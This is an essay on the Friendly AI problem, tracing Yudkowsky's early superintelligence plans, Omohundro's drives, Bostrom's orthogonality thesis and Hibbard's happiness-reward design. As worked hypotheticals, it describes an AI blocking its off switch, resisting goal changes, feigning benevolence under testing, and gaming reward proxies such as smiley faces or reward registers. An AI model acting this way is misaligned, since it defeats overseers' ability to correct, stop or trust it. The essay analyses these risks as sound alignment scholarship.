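# The Friendly AI problem, and whether an amateur's goal-driven AI could avoid it

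## What the Friendly AI problem asks for, and how it differs from making AI more capable

The Friendly AI problem is how to build a powerful AI whose goals benefit people and reliably continue to do so as the system grows more capable. "Friendly AI" also refers to such an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, introduced the term around 2001 at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A few years earlier, he had intended to build a superintelligence without any such precaution. Researchers now treat the problem as part of AI alignment, the wider field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

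Most of the literature is about well-funded projects or AIs far beyond human ability, but the problem does not depend on the size of the team. Amateurs have also planned such systems, and in recent years have run programs that act on goals. Amateurs here are people or small teams who build an AI without a worked-out theory of its goals, however well they program. Some of them thought they could ignore the Friendly AI problem and still get a harmless result. Whether they could depends on what solving the problem requires.

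### Three demands

Yudkowsky (2001), in the design document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI by its behaviour, as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers systems at that level and beyond, so a method that works only while the AI has limited intelligence, or only while it believes something false, is not a solution. The definition does not specify a mechanism. "Friendly" is a technical term, and a Friendly AI need not imitate human friendship or have pleasant manners. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, later shortened the definition to benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement".

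The builder must first choose a good goal. In 2001 Yudkowsky's working answer was that an AI should respect what people want for themselves, which meant causing no involuntary pain, death or alteration and trying to fulfil people's requests. He conceded that his one-line summaries of this goal made sense to humans but would mean little to an early AI. He rewrote this part of the theory in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Human values are hard to specify because they are complicated in ways people cannot see by looking inward, and because they change. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggest that an AI should learn values by watching people and asking them questions, and perhaps that it should do what people would tell it to do if they knew everything it knows.

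The goal must then survive self-modification, in which a system rewrites its own code, weights or goals, or builds a successor. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that an AI that judges changes by its present goal will likewise reject most changes to that goal. But this works only if the AI correctly foresees what a change will do, and they imagine it making a million code changes in a row. If each change carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Raising that to 99% requires cutting the risk per change to roughly one in a hundred million. Tinkering and spot checks are very unlikely to achieve this, so later work distinguishes precise self-modification, in which each step is proved safe, from the ad hoc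 kind.

Finally, the builders must be able to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky thought programmer error was nearly certain, and told designers to assume they would make "fundamental philosophical errors" as well as coding mistakes. He divided the work into content (the AI decides a given case correctly), acquisition (the AI can learn what is Friendly) and structure (the AI wants to learn it). He held that only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Content and acquisition resemble other AI problems of using and gaining knowledge.

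An AI that protects its goal will also protect a mistaken goal, so, like Gandhi, it will refuse the change even when its builder is trying to fix an error. The 2001 design has the AI treat its programmers' statements as sensory data that provide evidence about what Friendliness is, so that a correction serves the goal the AI already has. Yudkowsky also sketched a safeguard against rapid, unsupervised growth. While the programmers keep watch, the AI treats each increment of self-improvement as highly desirable, say +1,000. After 50,000 improvements without supervision, the value drops to −100 and the AI calls the programmers. After 51,000, it drops to −10,000 and the AI halts until they arrive. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI sound enough to understand the safeguard's purpose would in most cases be sound enough to do without it. All of this was a design on paper, and nobody had built a system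 to test it on.

### How a goal-driven system chooses

A thermostat that turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the cooling at 74 already steers a room towards a particular state. It has no picture of the future, though. A goal-driven AI does: it compares possible actions by their predicted results and takes the one that best serves its goal. To make "best serves" exact, the builder supplies a utility function U, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The system then chooses the action a that maximises its expected utility,

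E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability that the system assigns to outcome o if it takes action a. The formula keeps knowledge and goal in separate places. Better learning and more computing power sharpen the probabilities and widen the search for a good action. They leave U as it was.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave in Memphis in March 2008, uses the expected utility theorem from economics to argue that an advanced AI would behave as if it maximised expected utility. According to the theorem, an agent that does not behave this way leaves itself open to losses that bring it nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every leg. Omohundro expected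 a self-improving AI to find such flaws in itself and remove them. His claim is about where development ends, so it gives little reason to think that a particular program behaves this way today. A builder who deliberately programs an AI to maximise expected utility does not need to ask whether it will develop that behaviour.

Suppose a builder scores a cleaning robot on the number of rooms it cleans. If the robot hurries, it cleans 12 rooms and breaks 3 vases. If it goes carefully, it cleans 10 rooms and breaks nothing. The robot hurries because 12 is greater than 10 and the score doesn't count vases. The builder can subtract a penalty of w rooms for each broken vase. The careful plan then scores higher if 12 − 3w is less than 10, which means w must be more than two thirds of a room. If the builder sets w at half a room, the robot still hurries and breaks the vases. The builder also has to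 think of vases in the first place, and a penalty for vases doesn't stop the robot from breaking a lamp or hurting a cat.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that someone switches the robot off before it has cleaned any room. The hurried plan is then worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 0 = 10.8 rooms. Suppose also that the robot can first block the switch, which takes as long as cleaning half a room. Blocking leaves it with 11.5 rooms, so the rule selects blocking, and would do so whenever the chance of a switch-off exceeded about 4%. This preference comes from counting rooms, since the robot has no fear of death and its builder gave it no wish to survive. The builder can patch this too, by counting a switched-off day as 12 rooms, so that the robot has no reason to touch the switch. But if the builder counts it as 13, the robot gains by switching itself off. The correct figure depends on how many rooms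 the robot can expect to clean, so it changes whenever that number does.

Staying switched on is an instrumental goal for the robot because it helps with almost any other goal. In the classic treatment, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He called the tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in the Memphis lecture is a robot that plays chess. It will try to improve itself, because a faster algorithm would help in every later game. It will protect its utility function, because a version of itself that cared about something else would play less chess. It will also resist being unplugged and gather "space, time, free energy and matter". If it is forbidden to rewrite its own code, it may build a second program to make the changes. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions to goal preservation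 that he considered odd cases, such as an agent that adds a taste for revenge to its goals to make a threat credible. He later put the switch-off argument into one sentence. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained it to friends, while adults in his audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University site, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers gave it. Extra computing power lets the program search more board moves, but none of them is "disable the off switch". This is correct about chess programs, and about any cleaning robot whose planner contains only a floor map. The comparison of 10.8 with 11.5 arises only if the robot's model includes the switch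 and the robot can take some action that affects it. So the objection depends on how much of the world the system models, and the essay later considers algorithms with a wider search space. Yudkowsky's definition likewise applies only to systems that plan in the real world. The practical question for any given system is therefore whether its model includes the people and machines that could stop it.

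### Wrong goals and misfiring programs

The robot's vases can result from two different mistakes. Yudkowsky distinguished them in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008); Yudkowsky (2006) is the draft. In a philosophical failure, the builder chooses the wrong goal, so even a system that works perfectly does no good. In a technical failure, the code runs exactly as written, but the system does not pursue the goal the builder intended.

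His example of philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, or any other political system he favours. The programmer holds a factual belief, that the system will make people happier, and a value judgement, that happier is better. If he makes the political system itself the goal, the AI will keep pursuing it even after learning that the factual belief is false. If he instead makes people's happiness the goal and treats the system as a means, the AI could drop the system, much as an AI built by people who thought the Sun went round the Earth could still correct that mistake.

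Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with a story about the US Army that he warns may be apocryphal. Researchers collected 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half without error. In the Pentagon's trials, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Whether or not the story is true, this kind of failure is fairly ordinary, because two different rules can agree on every example the builder has.

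The broken vases are a philosophical failure if the robot's builder sincerely believed that only clean rooms matter, and a technical failure if he wanted a well-kept house and used the room count as a measurable proxy for it. Omohundro gives a more purely technical example, in which a chess robot that aims to make its internal register of wins as large as possible can increment the register without playing chess. The two kinds of failure are hard to separate, and Yudkowsky himself blamed the communism mistake on a lack of technical knowledge. But the distinction helps to show what a colleague could catch by reading the stated goal. The colleague may spot a philosophical failure, but a technical failure can occur even when everyone approves of the goal.

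### What capability work leaves out

Capability is how well a system achieves whatever goal it has. Engineers who improve the robot's planner succeed if it cleans 14 rooms instead of 12, however many vases it breaks. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate the distinction with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played Garry Kasparov at chess. Nobody could establish by inspecting the machine that it would beat Kasparov, but they might well find that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Whether it would win depends on its capability, while what it searches for is its goal, and they thought a strong guarantee was possible only for the goal. Reversing one sign in the evaluation of positions would make the same search look for the quickest defeat, with no loss of power.

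Tests are also less useful for Friendly AI than for capability. A shortfall in capability shows up as soon as someone runs the system, as when a robot cleans only six rooms or gets stuck under the sofa. An AI with a faulty goal can behave well for as long as good behaviour scores best in the test. The tank network passed a test on photographs it had never seen because they shared the flaw of the ones it had trained on. An AI that grows more powerful also moves beyond its test conditions, because it gains options it never had in the laboratory. Yudkowsky and colleagues add a worse possibility, that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one to keep its builders from destroying it, until it was powerful enough to stop. The AI would already have to understand that it was being tested, so a small builder should first expect the tank network's kind of failure, which requires no understanding.

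Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that as computers get faster, researchers need less intelligence to build an AI, because they can use brute force in place of insight. He thought they would still need just as much intelligence to invent a workable theory of Friendliness. On building an AI with vast computing power, he wrote that "any good hacker may be able to do it", and that with a single machine a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, someone might create one by accident.

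This is an argument, not a measurement, and Yudkowsky claimed only that the difficulty of Friendliness does "not obviously" decrease with computing power. Under his own division of the problem, computing power may well help with acquisition, since, as he noted, a more powerful learner should be better at acquiring human values if it wants to acquire them. The claim therefore holds best for structure. He also expected even an all-out project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. The small amount of labour would help an amateur, but on this account the scarce thing is understanding, which an amateur by definition lacks and cannot buy along with the hardware.

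Friendliness differs most from capability in the consequences of failure. A failed capability project leaves a program that does not work, and the team tries again, whereas a failure of Friendliness in a working system produces a capable machine with a bad goal. Yudkowsky therefore asked for "zero nonrecoverable errors" on the way to superhuman intelligence. He compared the designer to a bridge engineer who assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. For AI, his equivalent assumption was a system that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours and commands advanced nanotechnology.

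Yudkowsky thought this was the most likely course of events as well as the prudent one to design for, but a reader may disagree. If an AI improves over years and needs human cooperation throughout, its builders can recover from many errors. Yudkowsky answered that a traffic-control AI puts a few million lives at stake and a superintelligence puts billions, so even a 0.1% chance of the second deserves as much weight as the certainty of the first. This calculation supports taking care, but it does not establish that every goal-driven program has to be perfect on its first run.

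### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

During the 2010s, researchers largely replaced the term "Friendly AI" with "alignment." The old name had always needed explaining, because people took "friendly" in its everyday sense. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2004 that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. Friendly AI meant a system that is good for humanity and remains so while it rewrites itself, whereas alignment also covers more modest goals, such as getting a present-day chatbot to do what its user meant. Some writers keep both terms. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* uses "Friendly AI" for what MIRI hoped to build in 2010 and "alignment" for the technical difficulty that stood in the way.

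### What "avoiding the problem" could mean

An amateur who declines to work on the problem is not necessarily making a mistake. Yudkowsky wrote that not knowing how to build a Friendly AI is not deadly in itself, "if you know you don't know". He saw the danger in builders who assemble working parts without deeply understanding the whole and believe that the result will be friendly. So it matters why a builder believes this, and amateurs and their defenders have had several reasons.

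The boldest claim is that the system will be good by default, because a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out what is right and do it. If that were true, all three demands would be met without further work. The expected-utility rule counts against it, since more intelligence improves the probability estimates but does not change U. This objection applies only to systems built on something like that rule.

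Others hold that an AI is simple to instruct because a good goal fits into a sentence or a measurable signal, and the builder only has to write it down. A more modest claim is that the builder can correct the AI by trial, running it, watching it, and repairing what goes wrong, as programmers do with all other software. This is sound practice for a robot that cannot model its own switch, but the calculation comparing 11.5 with 10.8 shows where it begins to fail.

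A builder may also limit the system by giving it a narrow task, a closed environment or no power to act except by answering questions. The Utrecht objection supports this approach, provided that the limits hold. Or the builder may trust that anything he can make will be too weak to matter. That was clearly true of amateurs for most of the history of AI, but whether it stays true depends on how much capability one person can build or obtain.

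The last reason is that a developer can now build on a model that a company has already trained to behave well. He then relies on the company's attempt at a good goal, but he also adds instructions, tools and sometimes further training, any of which may change how the model behaves.

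## A young programmer's plan to build a superintelligence, 1996 to 2002

Yudkowsky once believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. He was a self-taught programmer of 17 when he published his first plan for reaching superintelligence. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing list post, he recalled borrowing a book by the novelist Vernor Vinge from the library. Vinge described a "singularity", a point in history beyond which people cannot extrapolate, and Yudkowsky immediately decided to spend his life on it.

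### The plan

In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, to a mailing list of futurists. The essay offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky observed that computing speed doubled with about every two years of engineers' work. If AIs of human ability did that work, the first doubling would take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, is four years, by which time the speed would have grown without limit. The calculation assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of thought and that nothing else, such as building a chip factory, takes time.

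Two years later, in September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) released his design in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a 210-kilobyte document that he considered half finished. It described a "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite its own source code. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that such a program might grow because more intelligence would let it make its code more efficient, and more efficient code would give it more intelligence on the same hardware. Suppose each gain leads to another k times as large. If k is 0.5, gains of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on add up to 2, and the AI stalls. If k is 1 or more, the gains never shrink, so the AI keeps improving. Yudkowsky called this threshold the "Transcend Point". He conceded that an AI might get stuck below it, perhaps for as long as ten years.

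Yudkowsky had not begun to build any of this. When a member of the list asked in June 1999 how the work was going, he replied that he was designing a programming language in which volunteers might one day write the AI (Yudkowsky, 1999). He also needed volunteers and a very large amount of hardware.

### Why he left the goals alone

*Coding a Transhuman AI* had a section headed "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have built-in rules that make them protect and obey people, and Yudkowsky thought programmers should not build in any such rules, because of his view of morality. Yudkowsky (1997) argued in *Ethics and Morality* that right and wrong are objective facts, independent of human opinion, so a goal can be mistaken in the same way as the belief that the Earth is flat. He compared moral truth to complex numbers, which nobody can picture but quantum physics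 requires. He thought nobody, himself included, knew what was truly right, so he wanted a mind intelligent enough to find out.

He also needed a reason to think that the AI would act on what it found. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with some goals that it could justify and others that its programmers had just put there. The AI would re-examine every goal each time it rewrote itself. It could work out a justified goal again after each change, but an arbitrary goal, once dropped, would not come back. He gave an 85% chance that there was a point beyond which the justified goals were certain to win. He did not conclude that people would survive. If a superintelligence needed atoms and did not consider humans valuable, he wrote, "we're dead", and he said he had no idea whether it would value them. He expected the outcome to be right, whether or not it included humans.

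An expected-utility argument told him to go ahead anyway. Yudkowsky reconstructed it years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. The gain from building a superintelligence, compared with waiting, is then

p × [V(build) − V(wait)] + (1 − p) × [0 − 0],

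where V is the true value of each choice if life has a meaning. The second term vanishes, so only the meaningful case counts, and in that case a superintelligence would discover the meaning and act on it. Anyone who objected that it might kill everybody was claiming either that killing everybody was right, or that nothing was right, in which case it wasn't wrong to build the AI.

Yudkowsky later pointed out that the values need not be zero, since a value of 100 for every outcome would cancel just as well. The algebra is correct, but he had wrongly assumed that a truth able to compel any mind would be the same as what people mean by "right". If there is no such truth, the AI has no reason to be good, but people would still rather not die. Their preferences belong in the second bracket, so it is not zero.

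Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, challenged Yudkowsky on the same list in December 1998. Bostrom observed that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He suggested that a superintelligence might well recognise good and bad but not necessarily care about them, so its builders should give it strong moral drives and make it value human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" and asked Bostrom to define "human". If the definition was too rigid, the AI might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to change themselves even enough to relieve their boredom. He thought any error in the original goal would either cancel out or grow, and he had no idea where a growing error would end. This explains well why a safe goal is hard to specify, but in 1998 Yudkowsky took it as a reason not to specify one.

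### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom generalized his side of the dispute in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name refers to the axes of a graph, where the position on one axis doesn't determine the position on the other. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed for some exceptions, such as that a very simple program cannot have a goal too complicated for it to represent.

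In its weak form, the thesis is only that a superintelligence with a worthless or harmful goal could exist. The cleaning robot that scores itself on rooms shows why this is plausible. If the robot read all of moral philosophy and concluded, correctly, that breaking its owner's vases is wrong, it would know more and might better predict how upset the owner would be, but its utility function would still count rooms.

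The strong form adds that good goals are no easier to reach than others, so a builder who doesn't aim at them shouldn't expect to get them. This doesn't follow from the weak form, just as the possibility of building a car without brakes tells us little about how many cars have none. The fact that most possible goals are bad for people is also weak support, because builders and training methods don't pick goals at random. Still, doubt about the strong form isn't enough to justify ignoring the goal. A builder would also need some reason to think that intelligence by itself reliably brings good goals.

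Some moral realists, who believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, argue that a superintelligence would have some motive to act morally. On their view, anyone who really grasps that an act is wrong has some motive not to do it, and a superintelligence would grasp this. A follower of David Hume would reply that a belief moves nobody without a desire, but Bostrom did not rest his case on Hume. Even if full rationality includes being moved by moral truth, a system could lack that part of rationality and still be superb at prediction and planning. That is enough to make it dangerous, whether or not the realist calls it rational. To answer Bostrom, the realist would have to show that nobody can build a powerful planner without also building in a moral motive.

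A mind able to think about everything could also think about its own goals, as the realist might point out, but it would need some standard by which to judge them. People have many competing desires, and reflection can turn one against another. An AI with similarly competing goals might also revise them, and the result would depend partly on the goals it started with. An AI with a single clear utility function would keep it, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

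Other critics doubt that intelligence and goals are separate in any real system. Evolution shaped both together in humans, and training a neural network adjusts the same parameters for both. Yudkowsky's 1998 argument about fading goals was an early version of this objection. He supported it by noting that intelligent humans substitute their own goals for those of evolution. But this example counts against him, because natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, and people now use contraception. Their goals did change as they became more intelligent, but they moved away from what evolution had selected for, and the builder of an AI has to fear a similar change.

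Modern language models strengthen the objection. A system trained on human writing learns moral concepts along with everything else, so good goals may be easier to reach from there than from a blank program. This is a real difficulty for the strong form as a claim about all AIs. The seed AI would not have had this advantage, because it was to develop with computer code as its sensory world. And when training does produce decent goals, it does so because of what somebody chose to train on, so a builder cannot count on intelligence to produce them.

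### A flaw to patch

In May 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced the second version of his design with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." That summer he and his backers founded the Singularity Institute with start-up money from Brian Atkins. Yudkowsky's first doubt, as he tells it in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, was that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Atkins, who was funding the work, was presumably one of them.

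Yudkowsky regarded this as a small flaw in an otherwise perfect theory. To fix it, he had to specify a fallback morality in terms a programmer could write down, which he had never tried to do. He credits this practice with changing his mind, and thinks his reasons for starting it hardly mattered.

A post from 14 September 2000 supports the story. In it, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that, unlike two years earlier, he now thought programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no meaning of life. He added that he ought to write a web page about Friendly AI, which he discussed at length the next year in *Creating Friendly AI*. He was still confident that he could produce a complete set of instructions for the AI at once if he had to, though he would need to take "some dangerous shortcuts", mostly by relying on trustworthy people.

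Until then, his strategy had rested on the assumption that any route to superintelligence was good and that the fastest was best. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how he gave up that assumption in 2001 but kept most of the strategy. He dropped a 1999 idea for a huge open-source project, but the institute would still start coding as soon as it had enough money, with Friendly AI as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. He blames this on having admitted his mistake so gradually. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later 20%, without ever reaching a moment that forced him to rethink the plan.

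### The halt and its critics

Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traces the change to the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that steers the world into a narrow range of outcomes. Examples include natural selection, human intelligence and an imaginary device that brings about whatever its owner specifies. Such a device could be enormously powerful and have no notion of right and wrong. Once he thought of superintelligence as an optimisation process, he no longer had grounds to expect it to be good.

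Late that year Yudkowsky looked back at his early proposals and concluded that, as far as they were coherent, they would have killed him and everyone else. He recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that he then had to say "I'm not ready", which lowered his status among people who respected only code. He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also refused to take comfort in having had no program to run, since he had fully intended to write one.

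He had believed he was allowing for the risk of a fundamental mistake. But to weigh that risk, he needed some idea of how much harm the mistake could do, and he didn't know enough to estimate it. "If you do not know the rules, you cannot model the penalty of ignorance," he wrote.

Yudkowsky had also been measuring himself against other would-be builders. He came to see that he was "not being graded on a curve". A builder who is more careful than his rivals may still not be careful enough, just as the best candidate in an exam fails if he scores 40 and the pass mark is 90. Yudkowsky concluded that he should not proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

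Some readers of the post thought this too strict. Tim Tyler doubted that the exam was pass or fail, because the future might hold a range of better and worse outcomes. Another commenter asked whether the same reasoning would have delayed the water wheel, which also had some tiny chance of leading to disaster. Vladimir Nesov, who defended Yudkowsky, thought a plan with a known 1% chance of success would be worth trying if disaster was otherwise 99.9% likely. But he wanted a builder to have a reason to believe in even the 1%.

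Several critics complained that thinking without building produces nothing anyone can test. One, signing as Shane E, compared Yudkowsky to a man who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it all his life. He added that a person who never produces anything never has to fail in public. A commenter called Caledonian wanted a formal definition of "Friendly", or at least something quantitative, rather than code. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, expected that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things and also lose the race. Ben Goertzel, who was leading his own AGI project, saw nothing odd in the approach, which he called theoretical AI research, but he doubted that theory alone would bring the big breakthroughs.

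Nick Tarleton answered that the novelist's method would look far more sensible if a bad novel could end the world. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to see a self-improving AI run. It doesn't answer Caledonian, because other people can safely check a definition or a proof. It doesn't answer Legg either, because a design can be concrete long before anybody switches it on. Yudkowsky told Legg that Friendliness was not a module to add to an AI, because doing the right thing "is the AI". If so, he needed a design as much as Legg thought he did. When a reader asked how his failures had affected his confidence, he replied that they had raised the standard an idea must meet before he relied on it, and had so far kept him from writing code.

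### How much weight the story bears

Yudkowsky wrote these recollections about six years after the halt, as lessons in how to reason, and he had a stake in the moral. He warned that memory is fallible and that he found his old writings too painful to reread. The surviving posts confirm the outline of his account up to 2000, but his word is the main evidence for the change in late 2002. The posts also contradict one of his memories. He remembered believing that progress towards superintelligence carried no "hint of danger", but in 1998 he had written plainly that it might kill everyone, and he had an argument for disregarding that danger.

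Nobody can know what his AI would have done, but it would probably have done nothing. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, which appeared two days before his account of the halt, Yudkowsky wrote that the people who announce AGI projects "are not even dangerous, as individuals". He worried only about the whole community of them, who could learn from one another's partial successes. By that standard the young Yudkowsky was harmless too, because he lacked the ability. His theory of morality gave him no protection, and if he had been able to build the machine, Bostrom's objection would have applied in full. His case shows that an intelligent, well-meaning builder kept reasoning this way for years after a critic had pointed out the gap, though a single case can't show how common such reasoning is among builders.

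In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. They want governments to agree to stop all attempts to build one.

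## Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward an AI for human happiness

The young Yudkowsky chose not to set his AI's goals because he thought nobody knew what was right. A simpler answer is to tell the AI to make people happy. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote a column on computer visualization, worked out a version of this idea in 2001, then defended and revised it in public for more than a decade. He thought intelligent machines might be a century away and had no plans to build one, but an amateur could easily arrive at the same idea.

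### Love in place of laws

Like Yudkowsky, Hibbard rejected Asimov's laws of robotics, but for a different reason. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) pointed out that laws are always ambiguous and take judgement to apply. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in its own rules. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

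By emotions he meant the values that guide learning. In animals, food reinforces some behaviours and pain discourages others. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding method in AI, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more. Hibbard wanted that reward to depend on human happiness. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the recogniser into a much more intelligent machine as its source of reward. The machine could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and value those predictions, which would give it a reason to consider more than people's immediate happiness.

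Hibbard anticipated some of the ways this could go wrong. He warned against simply maximising average happiness, because deaths can raise the average. If five people score 0.9 for happiness and five score 0.1, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.9 if the five unhappy people die. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. He also thought it dangerous to make a machine want human company, since people sometimes want to be alone. He insisted that machines have no values in their own interest, but this precaution is limited, because the cleaning robot had no self-interest either and still gained by blocking its switch.

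### The tiny smiling faces

In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that either a drug that made people euphoric or vast numbers of tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's goal. Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* used the example of smiling faces. An AI that had learned to recognise smiles might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If it was powerful enough, it might then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

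While such an AI is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people, so it passes every test. Once it can manufacture tiny smiling faces, pleasing people is no longer the easiest way to get reward. Its builders will frown, but Yudkowsky pointed out that by then the tiny faces will outweigh their frowns. If each smile counts +1 and each frown −1, a trillion tiny smiles more than cancel the frowns of eight billion people.

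When Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the chapter in June 2006, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a neural network like the one in the story about the tanks, and that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself, because the AI in his story was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human face.

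Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart doesn't settle how to classify them. A computer can distinguish a smiley face from a person by comparing pixels, but the pixels don't determine whether the smiley face counts as an example of happiness. If the training examples are three human smiles labeled happy and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars labeled not happy, then "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit every example. A bigger computer doesn't help, because the examples don't determine which of the two is meant, and the builder has to specify that some other way.

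In his last reply, Hibbard pointed out that people constantly rely on agreeing about such things, and that they agree almost unanimously about what is human. An intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as people do. He had proposed such a design in 2004. One set of learning processes recognises people and their happiness, and earns reward when people agree with its classifications. Another set learns how to behave, and earns reward when people are happy by the first set's criteria. The first set never stops learning, so people can keep correcting it.

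Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise again, because an AI rewarded for agreement could manufacture tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could answer that a good recogniser would reject the speakers too. He had the better case on these examples, because engineers could include odd faces and recorded voices in the training data. But the drug from 2003 is a harder case because it makes real people smile, so the AI would earn its reward even with a perfect detector of human smiles.

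Hibbard conceded some points. He withdrew the idea of a hard-wired recogniser and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, though he wasn't sure it would inevitably be unfriendly. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so he aimed for a design that made this more likely.

### Why a stronger search makes a proxy worse

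A better recogniser makes fewer absurd mistakes, but a single mistake can still determine what a powerful AI does, because the AI looks for whatever scores highest.

Suppose there are 1,001 possible plans for making people happy. The recogniser scores 1,000 of them close to their true worth, but it gives the highest score to the remaining plan, which is disastrous. A weak agent that looks at 10 plans at random and takes the one with the best score has about a 1% chance of picking the disastrous plan. An agent that looks at 500 has about a 50% chance, and one that looks at all 1,001 is certain to pick it. The risk rises because the agent examines more plans, even though the recogniser stays the same and misjudges only one of them.

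Tests on the weak agent give little warning. If its builder runs it ten times, with a fresh sample each time, he has about a 90% chance of never seeing the disastrous plan. He may reasonably conclude that the recogniser works and move the agent to a faster computer. Making the recogniser more accurate about ordinary plans won't stop the faster agent from choosing the disastrous one, which still has the top score.

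The example assumes that such a plan exists and that the agent can carry it out. These assumptions might not hold for a cleaning robot with a floor map. But an agent with more options has more strange plans to consider, and a recogniser is least likely to have relevant examples for those plans. Hibbard's human consensus is also weakest for them, because nobody has yet had to agree about them.

### The design of 2012

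In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard took up other researchers' arguments that a reinforcement learner might cheat, either by changing its surroundings so that reward arrives without the result its designers wanted or by tampering with its own observations. In the 1980s, a rule in Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO had done something similar by claiming credit for other rules' discoveries. Hibbard therefore defined the AI's utility by the state of the world as the AI models it. Such an AI gains nothing by holding a picture of happy people in front of its camera, because its model includes the picture.

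The AI still had to find out what people value, and Hibbard accepted that people can't accurately write this down. He compared the task to machine translation, where programs that learn statistically from large samples of language do better than programs that follow linguists' rules. But an AI powerful enough to learn human values is unsafe unless it already knows them, so Hibbard proposed using two agents.

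The first agent learns without acting. Many human-level AIs, which Hibbard assumed to be safe, talk with people while it watches. From the record h of these interactions, it picks the program q that maximises

P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|),

where P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce that record, and |q| is the program's length in bits. The second factor favours short explanations. A program ten bits longer than its rival has to make the record about a million times more probable to win. The first agent then reports the winning program, which includes a model of every person and what that person values.

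Hibbard proved that this agent would report its model accurately and do nothing else. Its score depends only on the program and the record, and the record is complete before it reports, so it can't raise the score by influencing anyone. The proof doesn't cover the human-level AIs that talk to people. A builder who already had those AIs and knew they were safe would have solved a good part of the problem.

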